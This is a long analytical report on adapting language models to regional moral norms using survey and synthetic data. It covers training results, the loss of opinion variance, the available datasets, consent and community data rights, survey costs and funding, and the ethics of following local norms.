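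The measure also counts disagreement within countries, so this drop doesn't mean that the models lost most of their knowledge of national differences. If half the people in each of two countries approve of something, two people picked at random, one from each country, will disagree half the time even though the countries don't differ. A model that always gave each country's majority answer would also score low if those majorities mostly agreed. But a score near zero, such as the 0.5 for one version of Google's Gemma 2, means the model gave nearly the same answers whichever country the prompt named.

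Training data from other countries matters too, as the results for one group of Nigerians show. The models had matched this group's answers especially badly. Three of the six models improved for this group after training on data from all 14 countries. When the researchers left out the American and Australian data but kept the Nigerian data the same, all six got worse.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used more data and a harder test. The training set had 100,000 answers from 12 countries (about 8,300 per country on average) to 15 survey questions, and the test used six other questions. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general values, and the model had to predict that person's answer.

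The most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters, improved from 49.7% correct to 57.9% after training. Always giving the most common answer across all 12 countries would have been right 52.6% of the time, and always giving the most common answer in the respondent's own country 63.2%, so the trained model was halfway between the two. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, improved more, from 38.4% to 53.0%, but was still only about as accurate as always giving the most common answer across all 12 countries.

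The 63.2% figure has an advantage because Ziaei calculated it from the test answers themselves, but a developer could get close to it by asking local people those six questions. For a norm that an agent will encounter often, asking local people directly may therefore be more useful than collecting thousands of their answers to other questions. Training on other answers is most valuable for the many situations nobody has asked about. Even for those, the test was easier than real use, since a robot waiter would not have a description of each customer's values.

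### Why training can erase disagreement

Ziaei also divided the standard deviation of the model's answers within each country by that of real people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. Tulu 3's ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50 after the survey training. It remained between 0.70 and 0.87 in the five Western countries but was only 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

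The simplest way to lose disagreement is to leave it out of the training data. Suppose 60% of people in a region approve of an act. During training, a language model adjusts the probability $q$ that it gives to "approve" so as to reduce its average loss,

$$L(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

where $p$ is the share of training examples that say "approve". The loss is lowest when $q=p$. If the developer trains on individual answers, $p$ is 0.6 and the best the model can do is to learn the true split. If the developer gives only the commonest answer, every example says "approve", so $p$ is 1 and the model learns to be certain.

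Training on each country's most common answer can also hide or exaggerate differences between countries. If 51% of people approve of an action in one country and 95% approve in another, both countries produce the same training examples. A country with 49% approval produces the opposite examples, even though its opinion is almost the same as the first country's.

But Zhang and colleagues and Ziaei both trained on individual answers, and their models still lost variety. Part of the reason is that in the main tests, each model always gave its most probable answer, which turns a learned split of 60 to 40 into 100 to 0. Ziaei checked whether this explained the loss by having the trained Tulu 3 choose answers at random according to its probabilities. The ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the probabilities had also become too one-sided.

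The training method can cause this. Ziaei trained Tulu 3 with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, not how often people give each. In another experiment, Ziaei used reinforcement learning and rewarded Qwen 3.5 for each answer in proportion to how many people in the country had given it. This reward favours always giving the most common answer over matching people's proportions. If 60% approve, always answering "approve" earns an average reward of 0.6, while matching the proportions earns $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. The model moved towards the most common answers, and its ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

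Some loss is also unavoidable when a model makes a single best guess about each person. If $X$ is the description of a person and $Y$ is that person's answer, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])\leq\operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

The model makes the same prediction for two people with the same description, even if they answer differently. Ziaei estimates that even a perfect model would therefore have a ratio of about 0.31 with these descriptions. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were lower still, and those for the Western countries were about twice as high, so the model must have failed to use some of the information about Africans in the descriptions.

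General training to follow instructions caused more of the loss than the regional data did. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 70B, the model Tulu 3 was built from, had a ratio of 1.22 and no gap between Western and other countries. The instruction training cut the ratio to 0.59 and opened the gap, while accuracy rose by less than a point. The survey training then lowered the ratio by a smaller amount and widened the gap further.

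Developers may be able to avoid some of this by training models on the full distribution of a country's answers. Da Silva and colleagues tried such a method on one small model, and it preserved differences between groups better than the CultureLLM approach. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the training data also differed in other ways.

An agent that only has to follow the majority doesn't need most of this variety, but if it treats a 51% majority the same as a 95% majority, it can't be more careful about norms that people disagree on.

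### Helping one group at another's expense

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a more selective use of regional data. The researchers trained each model only on data from the groups whose answers it had matched worst. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five worst-matched groups were all American, including men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. For Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, all five were Chinese.

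The training data consisted of each group's most common answers to survey questions unrelated to religion. Training used 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers tested the models on a question about how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured error as the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and the distribution of people's answers.

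Bielik's error fell by an average of 16.8% for its five target groups, which is a good result for such a small dataset and a question the model hadn't seen. But it rose by an average of 50.2% for Chinese groups. After training, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all older Chinese people. Qwen's error rose by 13.9% for the groups the training was meant to help and fell by 13.5% for Americans.

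The researchers suggest that the training pushed Bielik's answers upwards for everyone. This would make them more accurate for Americans, whose average is 6.7, and for Slovaks, whose average is 6.4 and whose error fell by 10.4%, but less accurate for the Chinese, whose average is 2.8. Bielik's improvement on American answers may therefore be due more to a general increase in religiosity than to knowledge of Americans. A test with only one question can't show which explanation is right.

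Losses outside the target region may not matter to a developer who will use the model only in that region, but they can matter for a chatbot with users in many countries. The average change across all the groups the researchers had not targeted was small and not statistically significant, because the Slovak gains offset some of the Chinese losses. A developer who checked only that average would have missed the Chinese losses.

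### How much of the training data is cultural?

Survey answers are a tiny part of a model's training data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined the rest, using a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by whether they had cultural content and by subject, task, place and language. They argue that much of the cultural information in a model's early training is missing from the later stages, so prompts and small corrections can't reliably bring it out.

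About 65% of the samples from CulturaX, a collection of web text for pre-training, had cultural content. The share was much lower in a dataset that teaches models to follow instructions (12%), one that teaches them which answers people prefer (18%), and one that teaches step-by-step reasoning (0.8%).

Subject matter explains much of the difference. Mathematics made up about 42% of the instruction samples and 89% of the reasoning samples, and few mathematics problems have much to do with culture. But the cultural share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88% in the pre-training data to 49% in the instruction data, 36% in the preference data and 26% in the reasoning data.

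The researchers' counting method probably exaggerates the fall. They labelled whole documents from the pre-training data but only the users' prompts from the other datasets. A web page is usually much longer than a prompt, so it is more likely to mention a festival or a national dish. They also sampled equally from most languages in CulturaX, which gave small languages far more weight than they have in the full collection.

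"Cultural" is a broad label here, too. It covers food, holidays and names, and was even applied to a request to translate a line about a knight and a king into Brazilian Portuguese. Human annotators often disagreed about the label, with agreement scores between 0.24 and 0.57 in the languages tested, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The label is therefore a rough guide to how often culture comes up, and it doesn't measure how much a model could learn about customs such as which hand to eat with.

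As the researchers added languages to a dataset, the samples covered more places, but the overall share of cultural content stopped rising. Large countries could also remain underrepresented in their own language. Among Spanish cultural samples with an identifiable location, 31.5% were about Spain and 13.5% about Mexico, which has far more Spanish speakers. How people create a dataset seems to matter more than the number of languages. In the Aya Dataset, which a multilingual community wrote for instruction training, 68% of samples had cultural content.

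Sahu and colleagues then tested two ways to use their labels. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the instruction dataset into 66 other languages, which produced about 3.1 million examples. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a finished model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the 474,800 examples with cultural content. Its accuracy on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, rose from 70.8% to 71.0%. Its accuracy fell by 5 points in mathematics and by 0.8 points on a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

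This is a very small improvement from nearly half a million examples, but most of them were translations of each other. If each cultural prompt appeared in all 67 languages, there were only about 7,100 different prompts. Translating a question about Thanksgiving into Vietnamese doesn't teach a model anything about Vietnam. The researchers note that earlier studies had more success with data collected for the purpose, and suggest that filtering a general dataset may be the wrong approach.

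In the second experiment, the researchers kept all 3.1 million examples and added the labels as text after each prompt and before each answer. This taught the model to connect, for example, a question about weddings with India and with social norms. They removed the labels from half of the prompts, and left out about half of the labels at random elsewhere, so that the model would learn to infer missing ones. This time they began with the unfinished base version of Tiny Aya, which scored 65.4% on NormAd after training without labels and 73.4% with them. Mathematics scores didn't fall, and the score on a test of social bias improved by 6 points, but the cultural knowledge score fell by 1 point.

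The experiments had different starting points, so we can't conclude that labelling is 40 times as effective as filtering. The two final models' scores differed by 2.4 points (71.0% and 73.4%). The labels also covered subject, task, place and language, so the cultural label may account for only part of the gain. Still, an 8-point improvement without any new examples fits the evidence that models often have information about a society's norms that they don't use. It also suggests that a developer should try to organise existing data better before paying for more.

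### Can models write the data themselves?

If real data from a region is scarce, a developer could use a large model to generate synthetic data. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play characters from China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Mexico or Japan. The characters had private goals and met in suitable places, such as a teahouse in Suzhou. Another model discarded bad conversations. The researchers then trained seven smaller models on the remaining conversations, along with notes about what each speaker intended and whether that intention reflected a cultural expectation.

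Six of the seven models moved closer to the countries' survey answers, while Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from predicting 31.6% of individual answers correctly to 39.7%. To check whether any extra training would have helped, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems instead, and it predicted about 33% correctly. Most of the improvement therefore came from something in the conversations.

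But nobody from the five countries contributed to those conversations, so the small models could learn only what the large one had already learned about them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may include stereotypes and caricatures. They based some of the scenarios on Social Chemistry, the mostly American collection that also supplied much of Delphi's training data. The method looks useful for making a small model as good as a large one, but it can't correct the large model's mistakes. The researchers also chose countries with plenty of survey data and left less documented cultures for later work.

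Simulated survey respondents have the same limitation. A researcher gives a model descriptions of people and uses its answers in place of theirs. This is a more detailed version of cultural prompting, and it costs almost nothing per person. Suppose 45% of people in a region approve of an act, but the model's simulated people approve 60% of the time. An estimate from 385 simulated respondents will be close to 60%, and increasing the sample to 385,000 will bring it even closer to 60%, giving the agent high confidence in a wrong estimate. As with data from another region, adding more answers stops helping beyond a certain point.

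Ziaei summarises evidence that such errors are large. Krsteski and colleagues found that relying on simulated answers alone biased their estimates by 24–86%, and recommend using some real answers to correct for this. Park and colleagues got much better results by giving models transcripts of two-hour interviews with the people they were simulating. The models reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. But researchers who can interview people for two hours could ask them about the norms directly.

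A simple calculation shows how much a mixture of real and simulated people might save. Suppose a researcher simulates as many people as she likes, asks some real people the same questions, and uses the real answers to correct the simulated ones. If the simulation explains a share $R^2$ of the variation between real people's answers, the number of real people she needs for the precision of a normal sample of 385 is roughly

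$$n=385\,(1-R^2).$$

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites research by Hu and Collier in which descriptions such as age, sex and education explained less than 10% of the variation in most subjective tasks. Even at 10%, a researcher using simulated respondents would still need about 347 real people. Simulated respondents may help researchers test question wording or guess which norms will divide people, but on these figures they can replace only about one real person in ten.

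### Does more data keep helping?

The table lists the amounts of regional data and the results. The measures differ too much to rank the methods by the size of their gains.

| Experiment | Regional data | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva and colleagues | German or Mexican target answers, with reworded questions | None on average in overall score | German averages moved further from the survey when models gave full answers |
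| Zhang and colleagues | 1,410–1,860 examples per country, from 20 people each | About 2 to 12 points in matching people's answers | Difference between simulated people from different countries fell below 11 (real people: 37.9) |
| Ziaei, largest model | About 8,300 answers per country | 8.2 points in accuracy on new questions | Spread of answers fell from 64% to 50% of real people's |
| *Cultural Misalignment*, Bielik | 1,180 examples from five American groups | 16.8% less error for those groups | 50.2% more error for Chinese groups |
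| *Cultural Misalignment*, Qwen | 1,003 examples from five Chinese groups | 13.5% less error for American groups | 13.9% more error for the target groups |
| Sahu and colleagues, filtering | 474,800 examples for all regions together | 0.2 points on a norms test | 5 points in mathematics |
| Sahu and colleagues, labelling | No new examples; labels on about 3.1 million | 8 points on a norms test | 1 point in cultural knowledge |
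| Liu and colleagues, best model | Machine-written conversations for five countries | 8.1 points in accuracy | Possible stereotypes, not measured |

The size of a dataset does not reliably predict how much a model will improve. About a thousand examples helped one model and made another worse, while nearly half a million barely improved a third. The number of examples seems to have mattered less than their content, the training method and what the model had already learned. In the targeted experiment, the larger model did better than the smaller one, but the two also differed in their data and in how large their errors were at the start.

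To find out whether the benefit levels off as data increases, researchers would need to train the same model on, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers from one region and test it on new questions each time. Most of these experiments used only one amount of data. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) compared two amounts in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*. They trained a small multilingual model on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran, in languages such as Korean and Farsi, and then gave it 237 survey questions in 13 languages.

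Choenni and colleagues found that training on 2,000 sentences changed between 9% and 43% of a model's answers, depending on the languages involved. With 10,000 sentences, more answers usually changed, but sometimes fewer did, as happened for German after training in Farsi or Russian. A small amount of text can therefore alter a model's stated values considerably, but these counts don't show whether the answers improved. Two amounts also aren't enough to show when adding more text stops making much difference.

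Delphi's accuracy rose much more slowly after about 1,400 examples, but both its training and its test used Americans' judgments. Sahu and colleagues, who examined more training data than any other team, say they "do not yet know how much culturally grounded data is required". They also don't know how much of its cultural knowledge from pre-training a model forgets during later training.

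## What regional data exists, and what does more of it cost?

Survey organisations, universities and AI companies have asked hundreds of thousands of people around the world about their values. But very few of them judged a particular act in a particular situation, which is the kind of data a robot waiter needs.

### Surveys of values

The World Values Survey has the widest reach. Its first seven rounds covered 120 societies with 94.5% of the world's population, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, a page from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond. The survey shares a core of questions with its European sister project, the European Values Study. The latter's *New dataset versions* reports that the two projects' joint data from the latest complete round comes from 102 surveys of more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, mostly between 2017 and 2022.

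The surveys cover about 1,500 people each. Even if interviewers question 20 people in each neighbourhood, a sample this size gives researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 55% majority. The samples are therefore large enough, even if the questions are broad.

The next round is also running late. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* gives the planned dates as 2024 to 2026, but Riksbankens Jubileumsfond expects the round to finish at the end of 2028. A country last surveyed in 2018 could go ten years without new data.

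Regional surveys run more often. Afrobarometer, a network of African research organisations, has run more than 270 surveys in 45 countries since 1999, according to *AB25 the first quarter century of giving voice to African citizens*. Its interviewers meet respondents face to face and use the language each one prefers. Similar "barometers" cover Latin America, Asia and the Arab world. These surveys mostly ask about democracy, public services and the economy, so they contain less about everyday morality than their size suggests.

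The Global Study of Everyday Norms is the only very large survey with questions about specific acts in specific situations, but most of its participants were students.

### Data collected for language models

AI researchers have built their own datasets, usually by having people judge a chatbot's answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They talked to 21 language models, often about their values or about something controversial in their country, and scored the answers. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

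PRISM is less global than its list of countries makes it look. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 42% of the participants, while 118 people came from Africa and 60 from Asia. Only 31 participants were Muslim, and 99% of the text is in English.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons, collected from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Participants chose the best of four answers and often explained why.

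The researchers also addressed a weakness of this kind of data, which is that people can choose only from the answers they are offered. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and would like it to mention her faith. If all four answers are secular, researchers can't learn this from her choice. When models wrote four answers in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

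Before collecting the comparisons, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person judged answers to 20 of 60 prompts, so about 1,000 people per country judged the answers to each prompt. A developer would want something close to this for moral norms, but these prompts were everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing.

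The Aya Dataset has the most languages. According to *Aya Model* (2024), 2,997 volunteers from 110 countries produced 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. They wrote and corrected examples of good answers, which is useful for teaching a model to discuss local life in a local language. But the data doesn't record how many people in a country approve of a given action.

The newest collection, Re3Culture, asks people directly which values should guide an answer, but it covers only four Asian countries.

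| Collection | Places | People | Years | Kind of data | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey and European Values Study | 92 countries and regions | Over 156,000 | 2017–2022, with a few later additions | Survey answers about values | Few everyday situations; slow to repeat |
| Afrobarometer, tenth round | 38 African countries | Usually 1,200–2,400 per country | 2024–2025 | Survey answers, mainly about politics and services | Little on everyday conduct |
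| Global Study of Everyday Norms | 90 societies | 25,422 | 2023–2024 | Ratings of 150 situated norms | Mostly students, mostly online |
| PRISM | Residents of 38 countries | 1,500 | 2023 | Scores for chatbot answers | English speakers; few Asians, Africans or Muslims |
| Aya Dataset | Contributors from 110 countries | 2,997 | 2023 | Prompts and answers in 65 languages | Volunteers; no measure of approval |
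| Community Alignment | 5 countries | 3,603 | Published 2025 | Choices between chatbot answers | No African, Arab or East Asian country |
| Re3Culture | 4 Asian countries | Over 700 | Published 2026 | Value priorities in situations | About ten answers per subtopic in each country |

The Moral Machine has far more decisions than any of these, but they are all about car accidents.

Central Africa and the Horn of Africa are among the least covered parts of the world. Afrobarometer is still studying whether surveys are feasible in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea and Rwanda, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). The Democratic Republic of Congo alone has more than 100 million people. The Pacific islands are nearly absent from the AI collections. PRISM, for example, had one participant from Oceania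 outside Australia and New Zealand. South Asia, the Arab world and most of Africa have survey data about values but very little about everyday situations.

### Why the gaps are hard to fill

Recruiting online is the cheapest way to reach people, but it excludes those who are offline. PRISM also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who use the internet only on a phone. Even in rich countries, the usual recruitment websites may have few local members. Yao and colleagues found that Prolific, the site PRISM used, had only dozens of potential participants in Singapore and in China, so they hired local companies to find people.

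In late 2025, Afrobarometer took only 12 days to carry out a phone survey in Zimbabwe with a target of 1,200 people. But *End-of-Term Evaluation of Afrobarometer's regional program 2023-2025* (Jallov, Noren and Matsinhe, 2025), written for the Swedish aid agency Sida, advises using phones only to supplement face-to-face interviews, because phone samples are less representative.

Language is the next difficulty. Afrobarometer has interviewed people in more than 100 languages, and for many of them a researcher can't just buy a reliable translation. Small translation errors can look like moral differences. If the word chosen for "inappropriate" is closer to "forbidden", people will apply it to fewer acts, and their society will seem more permissive than it is. To catch such errors, researchers usually have a second translator translate the questions back into the original language, then test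 them on a few local people. They have to do this for every language, however few people speak it.

Some governments prevent surveys or try to control them. Niger's military government stopped Afrobarometer from working there. In Mozambique, Jallov and colleagues report calls for the head of the national statistics institute to co-sign Afrobarometer's reports, which could give the state influence over the results. Researchers also leave out questions themselves. For Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* dropped questions about breaking religious rules and traditions from its value scale, then estimated the missing answers statistically from people's other answers. This is reasonable for comparing 90 societies, but a developer who trained an agent on such estimates would be using guesses about the most sensitive norms.

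War has a similar effect. Fighting in Ethiopia made a nationally representative survey impossible, and unrest in Sudan stopped the survey there. In Burkina Faso, so many people had fled their homes that Afrobarometer couldn't combine the country's sample with those of other countries. The people missing from these surveys may have different norms from those who stayed in safe areas.

Students and paid online workers are easy to recruit but unrepresentative of the wider population. Students also do some of the interviewing. World Values Survey Indonesia's *World Values Survey 8* reports that university students collected the data in Indonesia. This presumably keeps costs down and needn't make the sample less representative, but an older villager may be more guarded about sex or religion with a student from the city.

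The quality of the answers also varies. The everyday-norms survey included a question that people could answer correctly only if they had read the instructions. Of the 25,422 participants, 15,599 passed, and the pass rate differed greatly between societies. The broad findings held up when the researchers excluded everyone else, but doing so is a harder choice for a developer interested in one country. It would cut the average number of ratings per norm in each society from about 62 to 38, and it might remove people who were paying attention but had trouble with the wording.

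### Consent, and who controls the data

People's moral judgments, such as their views on abortion, alcohol or blasphemy, can reveal their religion, politics or sexuality. European Union law specially protects such information when it can be traced to a person, so researchers there normally need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it.

Removing names may not be enough to prevent that. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and banned attempts to identify participants, but acknowledge that a risk remains. The risk is greatest for people from places with few participants, whose data is also the most needed. Anyone who knows that a friend from a Pacific island took part in PRISM could probably find all of that friend's answers. Participants had 14 days to withdraw their data, but nobody can recall every copy of a dataset after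 it is published.

Consent to research is also different from consent to commercial use. Even public data can be hard for companies to use. PRISM's licence lets them reuse what participants wrote but restricts the chatbots' answers to non-commercial use, and the scores make little sense without those answers.

Individual consent doesn't give a community a say in how data about it is used. If 400 members of a small indigenous group describe its mourning customs, a model trained on their descriptions will represent the whole group, including members who would have refused. In 2019, indigenous researchers and their allies published the CARE principles, which call for indigenous peoples to benefit from data about them and to have authority over its use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of speech from its community to build language tools, and has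 kept control of the recordings so that outside companies can't exploit them.

A community's representatives may not speak for all its members, and could withhold data that shows disagreement within the group. But developers who ignore the community's claims may find that people refuse to take part, leaving the developers no good way to correct the model's mistakes about them. Negotiating terms also takes time and money that a budget based on hourly pay leaves out.

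### What people and surveys cost

Participants' pay is a small expense. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or roughly £10.50 each, so the whole sample earned around £16,000 at most. Yao and colleagues paid about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including the local companies' charges for recruitment, management and checking. Community Alignment's annotators, who had to pass a training phase, earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

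Face-to-face surveys cost much more. According to its accounts, Afrobarometer paid about $3.9 million for face-to-face fieldwork in 2024 and 2025, when it completed 41 surveys. That is about $96,000 per survey, or $80 per person for its usual sample of 1,200. Its other survey spending, excluding telephone work, adds about $147,000 per survey, mostly for staff. Afrobarometer's total spending over the two years, including analysis, publicity and training, was about $405,000 per survey.

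### A budget for one society

The 57,750 ratings in the earlier calculation (385 for each of 150 norms) would take about 160 hours at ten seconds each. At Yao and colleagues' rates, they would cost about $2,400 in China and $4,600 in Japan or Singapore.

An online survey would cost somewhat more than that. If each person gives 33 ratings, the developer needs 1,750 people, who must also read the instructions, consent and answer questions about themselves. At 15 minutes each, the survey would cost between $6,600 and $12,500, plus translation. This may be good value where most people are online and a good panel exists.

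To include people who are offline, the developer has to send interviewers. The table shows the estimated cost at Afrobarometer's prices, with 20 interviews in each neighbourhood. The translation cost of $3,000 per language is an assumption.

| | Each person rates 33 norms | Each person rates all 150 norms |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 2,050 | 751 |
| Fieldwork, at $80 per person | $164,000 | $60,000 |
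| Staff, training and coordination | $147,000 | $147,000 |
| Translation into five languages | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $326,000 | $222,000 |

The samples are larger than 1,750 and 385 because neighbours tend to think alike. The adjustment is much smaller in the first column because only four or five of the 20 people in a neighbourhood rate any one norm. The second plan is still cheaper, because reaching another person costs far more than asking one more question. Rating all 150 norms takes about 25 minutes, which is tiring but feasible with an interviewer present. Online surveys favour more participants and fewer questions each, because adding a participant costs little and bored participants easily drop out.

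At Yao and colleagues' rates, the time people spend rating would make up only about 1–4% of the total in both plans. Collecting fewer ratings would therefore save little unless it also meant recruiting fewer people. If four groups in the society need separate samples, the cost of fieldwork in the second plan rises to about $240,000.

Norms change, so the developer also has to repeat the survey. Repeating it every five years would cost between $44,000 and $65,000 a year for one society. A single round in 90 societies would cost between $20 million and $29 million. These are rough figures based on African prices. Interviewers in Japan or Sweden earn more, and a country at war may be impossible to survey.

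### Is recorded behaviour cheaper?

Phones, cameras and websites already record enormous amounts of behaviour, but developers may still have to ask people directly to learn their norms. To find realistic questions for Re3Culture, Yao and colleagues started with over 400,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, along with several smaller collections. They still had to recruit and pay hundreds of people to find out what people thought was right.

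Suppose a restaurant camera records 10,000 customers paying their bills. Someone spending ten seconds on each clip would need about 28 hours to mark which customers bargained. But the footage wouldn't show whether the waiter minded or whether the customers came from the region. It would also show who drank alcohol and who dined with whom, and most people in the background would never have agreed to this use of the footage.

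Serious moral choices are also rare. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019) proposed using a realistic driving simulator to collect more of them. The car accelerates by itself and the player can only swerve left or right, so every run records a choice between victims. This shows what people do under pressure, which a written question can't. But each person has to use the simulator, so the data is no longer a free by-product of ordinary life, and players may not defend a choice they made in a second.

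Behavioural data is most useful for finding out which situations are common, and perhaps for noticing that a norm is changing. For example, a sudden rise in bargaining would be a good reason to ask people about it again. Asking people is usually a cheaper way to collect the verdicts themselves, and they at least know that they are being asked.

### Who pays

Until recently, the United States government paid for much of the survey work in poorer countries. The Demographic and Health Surveys had covered over 90 of these countries, roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. The surveys are mainly about health, but they also include questions about whether a husband is justified in beating his wife, so they provide moral data where little else exists.

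In early 2025, the Trump administration ended the Demographic and Health Surveys programme's $236.8 million contract, which was meant to run from 2024 to 2029. Jerving (2026) reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that more than two dozen surveys stopped. New researchers could also no longer apply for the existing data, but registration later reopened, as King describes in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*.

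The DHS Program has partly recovered. It received a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation in July 2025, and several donors and host countries are paying to finish selected surveys. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reports that 15 surveys are under way in 2026 but that funding is slowing. Countries that had never relied on American money continued their surveys without interruption, while some others are still looking for support. Setting standards and keeping the data comparable depends on the Gates Foundation and a few other donors, so a country that pays for its own interviews can still lose the ability to compare its results with its neighbours'.

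Afrobarometer lost less, and Jallov and colleagues put its loss from USAID, the American aid agency, at 10–15% of its budget. The accounts show a larger fall in grants from the United States Institute of Peace, which dropped from $1.76 million in 2024 to $81,000 in 2025. Sweden, Afrobarometer's largest funder, gave more, and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations made grants they hadn't made the year before. Afrobarometer finished its round of surveys, but it spent about $528,000 more than it received and paused hiring for new posts. About 70% of its budget goes to collecting data, so it can't save much elsewhere.

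Governments have begun to pay for regional language models. Singapore announced S$70 million in 2023 for a programme to build models suited to Southeast Asia, and India chose the company Sarvam in 2025 to develop a national model with public support. But the disappointing results of several models built for India and Indonesia suggest that local text and computing power aren't enough. At the prices above, a national survey of norms would cost well under 1% of the Singapore programme's budget if fieldwork there cost about the same as in Africa, and probably not much more at local wages.

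AI companies also have a commercial reason to pay for regional data. More than 80% of the people Yao and colleagues surveyed in four Asian countries considered cultural alignment at least somewhat necessary, and most said they would use chatbots more for sensitive matters if it improved. The respondents all knew something about chatbots already, and they may not do what they said, but even a small increase in use could cover the cost of a survey in a large market. At least one company, Meta, has already funded and published such data.

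Once the data is public, competitors can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay or to keep its own data private. If companies keep their data private, several may pay for the same interviews. Afrobarometer has this problem with governments and institutions that use its data without contributing. It has also struggled to attract businesses, because many want weekly figures and African executives often avoid causes that might look political. Small countries are the most likely to go unsurveyed, since a survey costs about as much there as in a large country and the market is smaller.

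A company or government could avoid most of these costs by adding questions to a survey that someone else already runs. If each of Afrobarometer's usual 1,200 respondents in a country rated 33 of the 150 norms, the interview would take about five and a half minutes longer. This would produce 264 ratings per norm, enough to detect most majorities of about 60%. The main obstacle would be limited space in the interview, because the survey's other funders want their own questions included.

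## Should a machine follow local norms at all?

Suppose a robot waiter haggles over the bill in a town where nobody haggles, and a chatbot refuses to advise a man on punishing his wife in a town where most people think husbands may do so. Both have departed from local norms, but only the first has clearly failed. The usual argument for regional data treats the two cases alike:

1. Moral norms differ between regions.
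2. The agent has learned the norms of only one region.
3. So in another region, it will sometimes act against local norms.
4. So it will sometimes act wrongly there.

The third step follows from the first two, as long as the agent encounters cases on which the regions differ. The fourth also depends on the claim that local approval is the right standard for the agent's behaviour. The formula for excess risk assumes this claim, because it counts every disagreement with the local majority as an error. Surveys can't test the claim, since they show only what people approve of.

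Moral relativists hold that acts are right or wrong only by the standards of some society, while universalists hold that at least some standards apply to everyone. People on either side can favor machines that adapt to local norms or machines that behave the same everywhere. A universalist may want a machine to adapt because they believe that everyone, machines included, should respect the customs of the people around them. A relativist whose own society condemns wife-beating everywhere has no reason, by that society's standards, to build a machine that condones it abroad.

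Greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is friendly in France, but it can be inappropriate or even illegal elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi wrongly rated it as okay in Qatar. This is a mistake on almost any ethical view, because a greeting is meant to show goodwill and can do so only if local people recognise it as friendly.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of New Zealanders told the World Values Survey that wife-beating is never justified, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. This doesn't show that most Tajikistanis approve of it, because most chose an answer between "never" and "always", and some of them may think it is hardly ever justified. But if most people in some region did approve, a chatbot trained on New Zealand data would go against the local norm by telling a husband in that region not to hit his wife.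 Anyone who called this a failure would have to argue that his neighbours' approval makes the beating acceptable.

A model can be wrong about a norm and still give good advice. Ziaei's trained model wrongly predicted that every Kenyan would answer "never" to the question about wife-beating, but "never" would have been the right answer to give a Kenyan husband.

### From describing to prescribing

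In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that Delphi's developers did not supply the missing claim. They say that a system prescribes when it passes moral judgment on a new situation, whatever its developers intend, because a moral judgment is about how people ought to act.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Averaging could work there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. In some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on the average judgment could learn to reproduce them.

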